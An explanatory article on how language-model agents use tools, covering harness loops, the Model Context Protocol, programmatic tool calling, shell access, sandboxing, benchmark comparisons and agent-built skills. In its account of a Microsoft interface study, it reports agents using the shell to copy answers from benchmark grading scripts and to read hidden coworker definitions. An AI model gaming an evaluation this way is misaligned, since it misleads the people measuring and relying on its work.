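# AI agents that write their own tools, and the work of managing many of them

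## How a language-model agent acts through tools

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It acts, receives the result and decides what to do next, until the task ends. Agents search the web, edit files, operate browsers and, above all, write software. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) looked for traces of such agents in 128,018 projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, and estimated that between 22 and 29 percent had adopted a coding agent by February 2026. Early agents could act only by choosing from a list of functions that people had written for them. Many agents now write their own programs, build their own connections to other software and sometimes keep what they built. One person may have several or dozens of them running at once. This changes what an agent can do and what the person responsible for it has to watch.

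The model at the center of an agent only turns text into more text. Software first splits the input into tokens, short pieces of text that each have a number in the model's vocabulary. The model then produces new tokens one at a time, and the software turns them back into text. Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once. This limit covers the model's output as well as its input, as Bolin (2026) notes in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an engineer's account of OpenAI's coding agent Codex.

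A language model cannot open a file or send an email by itself. In *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today's Agents*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert gives the example of a user who wants all the research papers in a downloads folder moved to another folder and renamed by date. The model can describe how to do this, but carrying it out requires a harness, the ordinary software around the model that runs the loop, executes the model's actions and returns the results.

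### One call from start to finish

Anthropic's developer guide, *Tool use with Claude*, gives a complete example. The developer first describes a function with a name (get_weather), a sentence on what it does, and a schema, which is a machine-readable statement of its arguments. The only argument is a required piece of text called "location". The harness sends this description to the model together with the user's question about the weather in San Francisco.

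The model replies with a tool call, a structured request to run one named function with given arguments, in this case get_weather with the location "San Francisco, CA". The harness reads the request, runs the function and gets back "15 degrees Celsius, partly cloudy". It then sends the model a second message, which contains everything from the first plus the tool call and its result. This time the model replies with an ordinary sentence reporting the temperature and the clouds. Since this reply contains no tool call, the harness shows it to the user and stops.

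The weather function in Anthropic's sample code returns a fixed line of text containing the temperature, with a comment marking where a real lookup would go. The model's answer is the same as it would be with a real lookup that returned that text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model receives the schema and the result but never the code in between. The model therefore cannot tell from a single result whether a function works or is broken but returns plausible text. The model can also introduce mistakes. If the user asks about the weather without naming a place, some models fill in a city, as in an Anthropic example where the model supplies New York.

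An agent repeats this exchange many times during a real task, in what is called the agent loop. The harness sends the conversation to the model, runs any tool calls in the reply, adds the results to the conversation and sends it again, until a reply contains no tool calls. Lambert writes the loop in about a dozen lines of code. Robbes and colleagues describe a version with an optional extra step, in which the harness asks the user for permission before it runs a sensitive tool.

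The loop is simple, but the text the model must process grows as it repeats. Codex stores no conversation on the server between requests, so it sends the full history every time, and Bolin acknowledges that the total data sent therefore grows with the square of the conversation's length. Caching removes most of the repeated computation, because the provider can reuse its earlier work on the unchanged text. But the history must still fit in the context window, and an agent may make hundreds of tool calls for one user request. When the history passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. Tool descriptions also take up room in the window before the agent has done anything. Much of the interest in letting agents write programs comes from this limit, since a program can keep intermediate results out of the window.

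The harness also affects how well the model works. Lambert reports an NVIDIA experiment on SWE-Bench Verified, a standard test of real software problems from GitHub. The same model scored 3.8 percent with the Codex harness and 34.6 percent with the Qwen Code harness. Further training inside each harness raised the scores to 26.4 percent with Codex and 35.2 percent with Qwen Code. Lambert interprets this to mean that the model could already use Qwen Code but had to learn Codex. An agent's benchmark score therefore measures the model and harness together, and a comparison that changes both cannot show which one made the difference.

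In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) had a model alternate between written reasoning and actions. It answered questions from Wikipedia using three actions: searching for a page, looking up a phrase on it, and finishing with an answer. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a model to call five tools, including a calculator and a calendar, on practice calls it had generated itself. They kept only the calls whose results made the following text easier to predict. In their tests, they allowed at most one call per input, so the model did not work in a loop. OpenAI made tool calling a commercial feature in *Function calling and other API updates* (June 2023). Developers could describe their own functions, and the models returned arguments in the matching format.

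### Integrations and the Model Context Protocol

An agent's tool catalog is the set of functions that the people deploying the agent have written and allowed it to use. An agent with only a catalog is limited to those functions. Each function that touches other software needs an integration, which is the code and credentials (such as a password or access key) that let the agent read from or act on that software.

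At first, the developers of each AI application wrote these integrations themselves, one for every service. If ten applications each need twenty services, developers must write two hundred integrations, many of them nearly identical. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (November 2024) identified this duplication as the problem and proposed an open standard, MCP, to solve it. Under MCP, somebody wraps a service once in a small program called a server, and any application with a matching component, called a client, can then use it. The ten applications and twenty services now need ten clients and twenty servers.

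The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardized the messages that pass between client and server. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), uses the weather as its example. The client requests the list of tools, and the server returns the name, description and schema of each. Later the client sends the name get_weather with the argument "New York" and receives a temperature and a description of the sky. Errors also have a standard form. If a travel tool receives a departure date in the past, the server returns a message explaining the problem, which the client should pass to the model so that the next call can correct the date.

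Anthropic released MCP with ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and a few other systems. By July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), the MCP software kits had more than 400 million downloads a month, four times as many as at the start of the year. Some of these downloads come from automated systems, so the total is a poor guide to how many people use MCP, but the increase indicates that use is growing.

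The Model Context Protocol has a narrow scope. According to its documentation, it does not specify how an application should use the model or manage the context, so the agent's loop is unchanged. Somebody still has to write each server, and Anthropic was already recommending its own model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for that job in the 2024 announcement. Even then, some of the "human-written" catalog was code that a model had drafted and a person had chosen to install.

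### Four kinds of action

Agents differ in who wrote the operation they perform, whether that author wrote it before or during the task, and whether it remains available afterward. These differences yield four kinds of action.

| Kind of action | Who wrote the operation | When | After the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to a catalog function | People | Before the task | It remains |
| Program restricted to catalog functions | The agent wrote the program; people wrote every function it can call | The program during the task, the functions before | The program normally goes, the functions remain |
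| Arbitrary program run in a shell | The agent | During the task | It normally goes |
| Tool saved for later use | The agent | During an earlier task | It remains |

If a company wants to know which of its forty offices have rain, an agent with only a catalog of tools calls get_weather forty times and reads forty results. With programmatic tool calling, which vendors also call "code mode", the agent writes a short program that calls get_weather for each office and prints the names of those with rain. The program is new, but it can affect the outside world only through functions that people put in the catalog.

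If the agent has shell access instead of get_weather, it can run arbitrary commands and programs on a computer. It can then write a script that downloads the readings from a public weather site, if the machine has a network connection. No one planned for that site or wrote a function for it, so the agent writes the integration as well as the program. This script and the earlier short program are both self-made tools, programs that an agent writes and then runs as tools, but they differ in how much they can access.

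If the agent saves the script and loads it again the following Monday, the script has become a tool in the catalog's sense, because it exists before the task starts and will exist after the task ends. Unlike get_weather, the agent wrote it, and quite possibly no person has read it. *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes two experimental systems that work this way. MetaAgent turns accumulated experience into reusable tools, and Test-Time Tool Evolution writes and validates new tools while solving a problem.

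In the same survey's notation, an agent has an inventory *D* of tools. Each action is either a pair (*d*, *u*), where *d* is a tool in *D* and *u* is a valid argument for it, or a final answer that ends the task. For a catalog call, *D* is fixed and the valid arguments are values such as city names. Shell access adds a single tool to *D*, but its valid arguments include every program the agent can write. *D* grows each time the agent saves a tool.

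The form of a call does not show whether the agent is picking an existing program or writing a new one. In Codex, the agent runs a shell command by calling a function named "shell" with the command as its argument. Bolin's example is "cat README.md", which displays a file. This is close to a catalog call, because people wrote the "cat" program long ago and the agent only picked it. But the agent can also pass a thousand-line script to the same function. This ambiguity has existed since OpenAI announced function calling in 2023. One of the functions in that announcement took a database query as its argument, and a query is a small program.

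One product can combine these kinds of action. Bolin prints part of the tool list that Codex sends to its model. The list includes the shell, a function for updating the agent's plan, OpenAI's web search and a weather tool from an MCP server that the user has set up. The plan function and the weather tool are catalog functions. The shell runs whatever the agent writes, and a script that the agent saves in a writable folder is available for the next task. If the harness also offers an interpreter whose programs can call only the catalog functions, the product has all four kinds of action. The terms therefore describe actions better than whole systems, and "tool-calling agent" is a poor description of a product that also has a shell.

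Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, reached a similar view from the source code of 13 open-source coding agents. Rombaut compared them on other dimensions, such as how the loop works and how the harness shortens the history, and found that they did not fall into separate types. Eleven of the 13 combined several kinds of loop. The number of tools available to the model ranged from zero, in a program where the user does the navigating, to 37. That count is a weak measure of what an agent can do, since a single shell can do more than a long list of narrow functions. Rombaut left out Claude Code and other products because their source code was not public.

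This mixture of tools affects safety because the sandbox in Codex covers only the shell. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and accounts a program can reach. Tools from MCP servers run outside the sandbox and, as Bolin warns, have to enforce their own limits. The agent's own script may therefore have no network access, while the weather tool can reach whatever its author and its credentials allow.

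## Writing a program instead of making one call at a time

Separate tool calls fill the context window with descriptions of functions that the task may not need, and with results that the model only passes to the next call. This matters little with five functions and short results, but Anthropic estimates that an agent connected to thousands of functions may process hundreds of thousands of tokens before it reaches the user's request. Rai (2026), in *Beyond Plain MCP*, counted about 47,000 tokens of descriptions for a catalog of 200 functions, which the harness resent every turn.

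Programmatic tool calling avoids much of this, because only the text that the agent's program prints enters the context window.

### Moving a transcript from Google Drive to Salesforce

In Anthropic's example, a user asks an agent to download a meeting transcript from Google Drive and attach it to a sales lead in Salesforce, a system for keeping customer records. If the agent makes separate calls, the model first requests the document. The harness fetches it and adds the full transcript to the conversation. The model then requests an update to the Salesforce record, and because the transcript is one of the arguments, the model has to write it all out. For a two-hour meeting, this could add 50,000 tokens. The copying is slow, and the model may change or omit part of the transcript.

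The agent can instead write a program along these lines:

```
transcript = get_document("meeting notes")
update_record("sales lead", notes = transcript)
print("Transcript attached")
```

The first line stores the transcript in a variable, a named place in the program's memory, and the second passes that variable to Salesforce. The model writes three short lines and reads back two words. The copy in Salesforce is exact because the model doesn't retype the transcript.

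The descriptions also take up less room. In Anthropic's design, each function has its own small file in a folder for the service it belongs to. The agent lists the folders, opens the two files it needs and ignores the rest. Anthropic puts the total for the task at 2,000 tokens, down from 150,000. These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not a benchmark result, since Anthropic names no model and gives no number of attempts or success rate. The saving depends on how many unneeded functions the agent had loaded and how long the meeting was. It would shrink if the user wanted a summary, because the model would then have to read the transcript once under either method.

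Keeping data out of the model can also help protect privacy. If an agent imports customer contacts from a spreadsheet into Salesforce, the harness can replace the names and email addresses with placeholders wherever the model would see them, and restore the real values when the program calls Salesforce. Anthropic weighs these benefits against the extra work of running code that a model has just written. Unlike separate calls, such code needs a sandbox, limits on the computing resources it can use, and monitoring.

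### Cloudflare's Code Mode

In 2024, Wang and colleagues' CodeAct let agents act by writing code, which raised success by up to 20 percent on tasks that needed several tools and took 30 percent fewer turns. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, later built its own version on top of MCP, which Varda and Pai describe in *Code Mode*. The software reads the descriptions on an MCP server and turns each tool into a function in TypeScript, a common programming language. The agent then has a single tool, which runs the TypeScript the agent writes.

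The program runs in a sandbox with no internet access and can reach the outside only through the converted functions. When it calls one, the call goes to the harness, which holds the access keys and forwards it to the right server. The program never has the keys, so it cannot leak them. Cloudflare's sandboxes start within milliseconds, so the harness can create a new one for every program and delete it afterward.

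Varda and Pai also suggest that models might do better this way because of their training. Tool calls use special markers that do not occur in ordinary text, so a model can learn them only from examples its developers made up, while its training also includes real code from millions of open-source projects. This is plausible, but they present it as a guess, and their post contains no measurements to distinguish it from the simpler explanation that programs keep clutter out of the context window.

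*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 309 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of whether models call the right functions with the right arguments. Eleven models did as well or better when they wrote programs. The other three, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, scored 20 to 27 percentage points lower because they wrote the code for a line break as visible characters instead of starting a new line, which crashed any program longer than one line. The harness still receives a program as the argument of a tool call, so a model can write Python well but fail to format it correctly for the call.

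For most of the other models, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Programs had a clearer advantage when a task needed very many calls at once. When Claude Sonnet 5 made calls separately, it began to leave some out somewhere between 70 and 72 calls in one step, but its programs made all 100 calls in the largest test. The functions only returned their own arguments, so the results show that recent models can express calls as code, but not whether they finish more real work that way.

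Cloudflare later applied the same technique to its own API, the set of operations that its service offers to other software. The API has more than 2,500 operations, and Carey calculates in *Code Mode* that describing each one as a separate tool would take 1.17 million tokens. Cloudflare's server instead offers two functions, search() and execute(), whose descriptions take about 1,000 tokens. Both accept a JavaScript program. Programs passed to search() search the API's full specification, which stays on the server, and those passed to execute() send requests to the API.

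Suppose a user asks an agent to protect a website from attackers who flood it with traffic. In Carey's example the agent first learns from the documentation that it needs firewall and anti-flooding rules, and then makes four calls:

1. It searches the specification for operations whose addresses mention firewalls or rule sets, and gets back a list of ten.
2. It searches again, inside the entry for one of those operations, and finds the exact names of the rule categories.
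3. It executes a program that lists the rule sets already on the site. An anti-flooding set and a firewall set both exist.
4. It executes a program that fetches both sets, so that it can decide what to change.

Carey reports a saving of 99.9 percent, but the baseline is a server that nobody could use, since its 1.17 million tokens would not have fitted into the largest context windows of the time. The 1,000 tokens also leave out what the searches return. Tool search, in which the agent looks up descriptions only when it needs them, is a more realistic comparison. It adds one turn, according to Anthropic's *Manage tool context*. It keeps unneeded descriptions out of the context but does not reduce the results, so the meeting transcript would still pass through the model twice.

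### A catalog or a shell

Programmatic tool calling still limits the agent to the tools in its catalog, while a shell such as Bash does not. Mak, Suresh and colleagues compared the two directly in the Microsoft study *Is Bash All You Need?* (September 2026). They ran Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on the same tasks, with the same basic instructions and stopping rules, and changed only the interface. Four of the interfaces were separate catalog calls, catalog calls plus a shell, a shell alone, and programmatic tool calling. A fifth added tools that the agent saved between tasks, with no detectable gain over the shell alone.

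The tasks came from two benchmarks of office work. TheAgentCompany simulates a software company with a chat system, file storage, a code host and a project tracker, plus 17 coworkers played by another model. One task is to screen résumés in the file store against hiring requirements posted in the chat. The benchmark has 174 tasks, and the researchers wrote a catalog of 60 functions for them. APEX-Agents has 480 tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, such as reviewing a contract or building a valuation in a spreadsheet, and its catalog has 20 functions. Both benchmarks give partial credit. Each cell in the table gives the result for Opus 4.8 first and GPT-5.5 second.

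| Benchmark and interface | Score (%) | Tokens per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TheAgentCompany** | | | |
| Separate catalog calls | 44.9 / 45.3 | 945,000 / 465,000 | $1.20 / $0.66 |
| Catalog calls plus shell | 67.2 / 66.3 | 569,000 / 508,000 | $0.55 / $0.60 |
| Shell alone | 69.4 / 67.1 | 264,000 / 377,000 | $0.37 / $0.56 |
| Programmatic tool calling | 52.9 / 45.1 | 406,000 / 242,000 | $0.64 / $0.54 |
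| **APEX-Agents** | | | |
| Separate catalog calls | 41.1 / 39.8 | 397,000 / 328,000 | $0.73 / $0.52 |
| Catalog calls plus shell | 47.2 / 45.5 | 396,000 / 257,000 | $0.60 / $0.42 |
| Shell alone | 48.5 / 44.6 | 215,000 / 176,000 | $0.48 / $0.40 |
| Programmatic tool calling | 40.1 / 37.8 | 337,000 / 256,000 | $0.61 / $0.48 |

Agents with only a shell scored 21.8 to 24.5 points higher on TheAgentCompany than agents making separate catalog calls, and 4.8 to 7.4 points higher on APEX-Agents, while using 19 to 72 percent fewer tokens. On TheAgentCompany, the share of tasks they completed in full was about half, compared with about a quarter for agents making separate catalog calls. Giving agents both the shell and the catalog made no detectable difference to the score compared with the shell alone.

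Using fewer tokens does not always reduce time and cost by the same proportion, although Anthropic's transcript example assumes it does. In the table, GPT-5.5 used 48 percent fewer tokens on TheAgentCompany with programmatic tool calling than with separate calls, but cost only 18 percent less and took slightly longer. Most of the tokens in a long task are repeated history, which providers bill at a reduced rate, so removing them lowers the cost by a smaller percentage than it lowers the token count.

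A shell lets an agent combine many steps in one program and also reach operations that nobody put in the catalog, so its lead does not prove that code is the better format. Programmatic tool calling only lets the agent combine steps, and it did little for the scores. Compared with separate calls, it added 3.5 points on average on TheAgentCompany and lost 1.5 on APEX-Agents, a loss small enough to be chance. Most of the shell's advantage must therefore come from something else, most likely the additional operations it can reach. The catalog did not cover every operation that the shell could use, and agents with separate calls failed mainly because they delivered incomplete work or could not get access to something.

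Some of the gap may come from the agents' trouble with the restricted programs. On TheAgentCompany, only 65 percent of their program runs reported success, compared with 92 percent of shell commands. Mak and colleagues suspect that coordinating several calls inside one program makes errors harder to handle. Models have also had a lot of practice with shell commands.

During development, some agents used the shell to find the benchmark's grading scripts in a public code repository and copy the answers. Others used it to read the files that defined the simulated coworkers instead of asking the coworkers anything. The researchers blocked the repository and encrypted the files before the runs they report. Agents with only catalog functions could not take these shortcuts.

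No interface helped much with professional judgment. On APEX-Agents, most failures came from omitting requirements, misapplying rules or getting numbers wrong, whichever interface the agent used. The choice of interface made the most difference in software engineering and the least in corporate law.

In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) come close to separating the effect of writing code from the effect of being able to do more. They ran two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, with three sets of tools: the normal set, a shell with read-only file tools, and a single function that runs Python and shell code. All three sets let the agent execute code, so it could do roughly the same things with each. The agents worked on 93 computing tasks and 100 repairs to real software projects, with three attempts at each.

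Success rates with the single function stayed within three points of the next cheapest set in every case, but costs differed more. On the computing tasks, the single function was 25 percent cheaper for Claude Code and 7 percent cheaper for Codex, though the second figure could be due to chance. On software repairs, it was 20 percent cheaper for Codex and 14 percent more expensive for Claude Code. The increase for Claude Code could also be due to chance, but the agent clearly produced more output tokens, 40 percent more. The normal set includes an editing tool that replaces one passage with another. Without it, Claude Code had to write a small Python script for every change to a file, and the extra output grew with the amount of editing.

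So for agents that can already run code, packaging calls into a program changes the cost but has little effect on the outcome. This strengthens the case that the shell's lead in Microsoft's study came largely from what it could access. For an agent that starts with no way to run code, writing a program can change the outcome too.

### Telling the agent what each function returns

Rai's study, from November 2026, is the most careful test of programs against separate MCP calls. Rai pre-registered the hypotheses and analysis, writing them down before the final test, which prevents a researcher from choosing the most flattering comparison afterward. The test used 12 simulated services with 42 functions, for jobs such as billing, support and calendars. Three open-weight models, small enough to run on one machine, each attempted 119 tasks. A task succeeded if the services' final state passed an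 automatic check.

The main measure combined success with cost:

*U* = success − 0.01 × (tokens ÷ 1,000) − 0.002 × seconds

An extra 10,000 tokens thus cancel out a tenth of a success. On this measure, programs beat separate calls by 0.364 for Qwen3.8-27B and by 0.861 for Nemotron-3-Nano. Gemma-4-26B also gained, but the difference could be due to chance. Much of the improvement comes from token use, which fell by 70 to 90 percent. Nemotron's success rate rose by 19 percentage points, which accounts for 0.19 of its gain, and the 67,000 tokens it saved per task account for another 0.67. The success rates alone are more useful to readers who care little about token use.

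| Model | Separate calls | Programs, return values not described | Programs, return values described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 97.5% | 99.2% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 66.4% | 89.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 16.0% | 55.5% |

The last two columns differ only in whether each function has a short note on what it returns: the field names, their types, and whether to expect one record or a list. Without these notes, Gemma lost 23 points and Nemotron almost 40, and both went from doing better with programs than with separate calls to doing worse.

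The notes matter because an agent writing a program has to decide how to use each result before seeing it. Suppose the agent has to look up a customer and then email them. With separate calls, the model reads the customer record before it writes the next call, and can see that the address is in a field called "contact_email". In a program, it has to name that field before the lookup has run. If it guesses "email", or expects one customer where the function returns a list, the program stops with an error. Rai allowed up to three runs per task, so the agents had some chance to correct such mistakes.

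Existing tool descriptions often leave out the form of a tool's output. The sample of generated TypeScript in Varda and Pai's post lists the arguments of each function, but describes every output as a set of fields with any names and contents. OpenAI's developer guide *Programmatic Tool Calling* recommends declaring the output fields and their types. If nobody knows the form of a result in advance, the guide recommends having the model call the function directly so that it can look at the result.

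Rai wrote the notes by hand and refined them on practice tasks, so the experiment does not show how much an average developer's description would help. The simulated services also answered instantly. Real services take time to answer each call, which would probably favor programs that make several calls at once.

Rai most wanted to test whether adding a small second model, which picks the relevant functions before the agent starts, would improve on programs alone. Over 238 tasks, the second model seemed to help Gemma and Nemotron and slightly hurt Qwen, but all three effects were small enough to be chance. Writing better descriptions of return values helped more than adding the second model.

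In a small trial of ten tasks with Qwen, Rai also enlarged the catalog. With 200 functions, separate calls used about 148,000 tokens per task and programs used about 8,000. With 2,000 functions, the descriptions alone overflowed the context window, and the agent that made separate calls could not do any of the tasks. The agent that searched for functions and wrote programs completed nine of the ten.

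### Which tasks gain from a program

*E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026), from Tencent, shows that programs restricted to a catalog can do more than save tokens. The researchers built simulated versions of a game platform, a music service and a meeting service, and wrote 323 tasks that change their data. For example, an agent might have to find all the songs in a user's favorites that are no longer available and put them in a new playlist. An agent got credit only if the final database matched the correct one exactly. The researchers tested 11 models with separate calls, then gave the same models a function that runs Python programs over the same catalog.

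All 11 models improved. Average success on a single attempt rose from 54.6 to 63.9 percent, while tool calls fell from 60 per task to 16. Of the two models also in Microsoft's study, Opus 4.8 gained 12 points and GPT-5.5 gained 5. GPT-5.5 had gained nothing from programmatic tool calling in that study.

Much of this difference comes from the tasks. An average *E-Bench* task requires about 25 separate changes to the database, and missing even one item, such as a song, means failure. A loop can repeat the same step for every item on a long list without skipping any. The gains were largest, at about 10 points, on tasks that required filtering by several conditions or collecting a complete set of data. They were smallest, at 7.6 points, on tasks that required exact judgments about a threshold or a free time slot. Much of the work in Microsoft's benchmarks consists of writing documents, interpreting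 rules and dealing with coworkers, which involves fewer repeated steps that a loop could handle.

The agents in *E-Bench* could write programs or make separate calls, and Zheng and colleagues found that they tended to write programs for demanding tasks and make separate calls for easy ones. Microsoft's agents had to put every action in a program, so *E-Bench* may be the better guide to a product that offers both options. Programs did not make the agents dependable, however. The best model succeeded on all three attempts at 69 percent of the tasks.

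*From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) compares programs with separate tool calls on 34 tasks from MCP-Bench, a benchmark built on working MCP servers, using other models to judge the results. Programs used fewer tokens, less time and far fewer turns, with similar quality overall. But they scored lower on some tasks that involved three servers, because the agent had planned the whole job in advance and left out a condition, such as what to do if the first search found nothing. An agent making separate calls sees the empty result and can change course.

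Separate calls also did better at times on open-ended reading, such as tasks with the Wikipedia and Reddit servers. A model has to read a discussion to decide whether it is relevant, and what it reads may change what it looks for next. A program can sort posts by date or search them for a word, but it cannot use what they say to reconsider what the user wanted. For these tasks, the model needs to see the intermediate text that a program would keep out of its context window.

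### Choosing an interface

Separate calls suit tasks that have few steps or require the model to consider each result before it acts again. Programmatic tool calling suits work with many calls or large results, if ordinary code can process the data and the functions have documented return values. A shell is the strongest general choice for software work and for jobs that involve multiple files and applications, but only where its operators can isolate it, because it can run any command. Mak and colleagues reach largely the same conclusion about shells and catalogs, but warn that it may not hold for later models.

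When a customer asks for the status of an order, the model needs only one call to a catalog function, which returns one line for it to pass on. A program would wrap the same call in extra text and require a sandbox, with no intermediate results to save. OpenAI's guide recommends a direct call for any single lookup or action. Offering programs as well should do little harm, since accuracy and effort in *E-Bench* hardly changed on the tasks where models didn't use them. An agent with only a shell would first have to work out how to contact the order system, which the catalog function already does.

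A manager wants to know which orders in a 10,000-row spreadsheet are still pending. If each row is 30 tokens, reading the sheet takes 300,000 tokens, and the model has to keep track of 10,000 entries without a mistake. In Anthropic's version of this case, a program filters the rows and shows the model only five. *E-Bench* found the largest gains in this kind of work.

Because the model sees only the program's small output, it cannot notice what the program left out. If some clerks entered "awaiting payment" instead of "pending", a filter for the word "pending" drops those orders silently. A more careful program would first print every status in the sheet with its number of rows, which takes a few dozen tokens. And if the manager wants to know which customers sound angry, the model has to read their comments itself, and a program can only fetch them in batches.

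The agent may also need a shell, depending on the rest of the job. If the spreadsheet is in an online service and the catalog has a function that returns its rows, programmatic tool calling is enough. If the agent also has to compare the sheet with a folder of PDF invoices and produce a formatted report, it will probably need a shell to run software that isn't in the catalog. That second job resembles the work in APEX-Agents, where the shell led by 5 to 7 points.

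If a company wants an agent only to look up invoices and issue refunds of up to $100, it should write one function that reads invoices and another that issues refunds and enforces the limit. A shell with the payment system's credentials would let the agent do anything those credentials allow. Adding a tool catalog wouldn't help, because the agent could bypass it through the shell.

Programmatic tool calling keeps the agent to those two functions, but it does not limit how often a program calls them. A faulty loop could issue 500 refunds of $90 in one run, each within the limit. OpenAI therefore recommends direct calls by default for actions that change data or need approval. Developers can set whether the model may call each function directly, from a program, or both. The company in this example could let programs read invoices but require a direct call for every refund. OpenAI also advises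 developers to check the arguments and permissions of each call in their own software, even when it comes from a program, and to design functions so that a repeated call does not repeat the payment.

The catalog needs the same attention, because programmatic tool calling restricts an agent only as much as the functions in the catalog do. OpenAI lists shells among the tools a program may call, and a catalog that contains a shell restricts very little. Cloudflare's catalog has only two functions, but one of them, execute(), can send requests to any part of the company's API. The permissions the user selects when connecting the agent determine what it may do. A payment company that used this design would have to put its restrictions in those permissions. If they covered reading but not refunds, the payment system would refuse any refund a program requested.

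## Tools that agents build and keep

Most of the programs in these comparisons served a single task. An agent that needed the same program later had to write it again. Keeping the program as a tool avoids the rewriting, but someone then has to check the tool, find it when a task needs it, and fix it when the software around it changes.

### From a throwaway script to a skill

An agent that has to find out how much one customer owes a company might write a throwaway script, ten lines of Python that it runs once and never uses again. If the task covers forty customers, the agent may put the code in a file that accepts a customer's name and run it once for each. The script is then a tool reused within a task, and it disappears when the harness deletes the sandbox at the end. If the agent can keep the file in a folder that remains after the sandbox is deleted, the script becomes a tool saved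 across tasks.

The records may be in an accounting service that nobody has connected to the agent. The agent can write its own code to log in and request them. This code is a self-built integration, which the agent can discard or save like any other program. A person usually still has to supply the credentials. In Microsoft's comparison of tool interfaces, the agents that could save tools built several integrations and used one of them, a program for the simulated company's file store, in 122 of 348 runs.

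A skill is a saved folder of written instructions that an agent can load for a kind of task. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how much skills help, requires each skill to have an instruction file and allows scripts, templates and worked examples beside it. A skill for the accounting task might explain which of two date fields determines whether a payment is late, and include the script that adds up the debts. The harness usually shows the agent only each skill's name and a short description, and the agent opens the instructions if the skill seems relevant. About 60 percent of the 767,430 skills that Li and colleagues could download contained only the instruction file.

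The extreme case of tool building is a "seed agent", which starts with a single tool that creates other tools. It cannot read a file until it has written a tool that reads files. It can eventually do whatever an agent with a shell can do if the tools it creates can run any code, but very little if they run in a narrow sandbox. People still supply the model, the harness, the computer and the credentials.

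Two systems from 2023 set the pattern for later ones. LATM, short for "Large Language Models as Tool Makers", had GPT-4 write tools from a few worked examples for a weaker model to use, as Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*. The expensive model wrote each tool once, and the cheaper model then used it many times. Voyager played the computer game Minecraft and kept a growing library of programs it had written. It checked these programs and revised them in response to what happened in the game, according to *MUSE-Autoskill* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026).

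### The life cycle of a tool

**Noticing a need.** Agents often carry on with basic commands when a tool would help. To address this, *LIVE-SWE-AGENT* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds a reminder to a coding agent that starts with only a shell. After each command, the harness returns the output with a prompt to reflect on the work so far and decide whether a new tool would help with the current task. The opening instructions also tell the agent to write at least a simple editing tool, and explain that its tools need not be general.

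Live-SWE-agent writes its tools as Python files and runs them from the shell. Its editing tool prints a warning when it can't find the text it is supposed to replace. The standard command `sed` changes nothing in that case but still reports success, so the agent may wrongly treat the file as corrected.

Another tool came from a problem in Open Library, a project that catalogs books. The test files were in MARC, a format for library records, and some were binary, so a person or model could not read them as text. The agent wrote a program that extracts the language fields from a MARC file and prints them. The agent could hardly have planned this tool at the start, because it learned only during the work that the files' contents mattered.

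**Testing.** A tool that runs without an error message may still give wrong answers, so a better test compares its answers with known ones. At Amazon, Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems*, did this for an agent that diagnoses alarms on warehouse loading docks. The agent follows a written procedure with 44 decisions, such as whether a robot's error rate exceeds a threshold. The system builds a tool for each decision in four steps:

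1. An agent works through three past cases by writing ordinary code. The system records the code, the form of the data and whether each answer was right.
2. A model writes a tool from this record and the text of the procedure.
3. The system runs the tool on 100 to 200 past cases with known answers.
4. If the tool gets any of them wrong, a model diagnoses the failures and rewrites the tool, for up to three rounds. The system keeps the version with the most right answers.

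Kujanpää and colleagues then tried the tools on new cases and counted a tool as successful only if it got every case right. When the model had only the text of the procedure, 75.7 percent of its tools succeeded. This rose to 84.9 percent with the record of past work, 89.3 percent with the repair rounds alone, and 94.5 percent with both. The people who wrote the procedure had left out details such as field names and how to treat missing values, and the model could learn these only from the data.

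Most agents have no such collection of answers. MUSE-Autoskill, which Lin and colleagues built at ByteDance, can write tests for the code in its skills, and it adds a skill to its library only after any tests pass. The tests catch crashes and careless mistakes, but an agent that has misunderstood the task may write the same misunderstanding into them. Written instructions are even harder to test, and MUSE-Autoskill evaluates them by how well they work when an agent follows them.

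When an agent saves a tool, the next agent needs to know what it does and how to call it. Tam and colleagues trained a small model to both write and use tools, and during use it saw only a tool's schema, not its code. An unclear schema led to wrong answers, which lowered the model's reward for writing that tool. MUSE-Autoskill also attaches a file of notes to each skill, where agents record failures, odd input formats and other lessons from using it.

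A library of ten tools fits in a short list, but an agent has to search a large one. For *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) collected 34,198 public skills and mixed in those written for SkillsBench tasks. When Claude Opus 4.6 could search repeatedly and inspect the results, the first five results contained 65.5 percent of the task's skills. A single search using the task description found 47 percent.

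Agents also failed to open useful skills they had been given. Opus 4.6 passed 55.4 percent of the tasks when told to load all the right skills, and 51.2 percent when it could choose which to load. It passed 40.1 percent when it had to search the whole collection, and 38.4 percent after the skills written for these tasks were removed from the collection. Without any skills, it passed 35.4 percent. Two other models did slightly worse when searching the reduced collection than with no skills. Public collections can also contain malicious skills, which is a problem for permissions rather than search.

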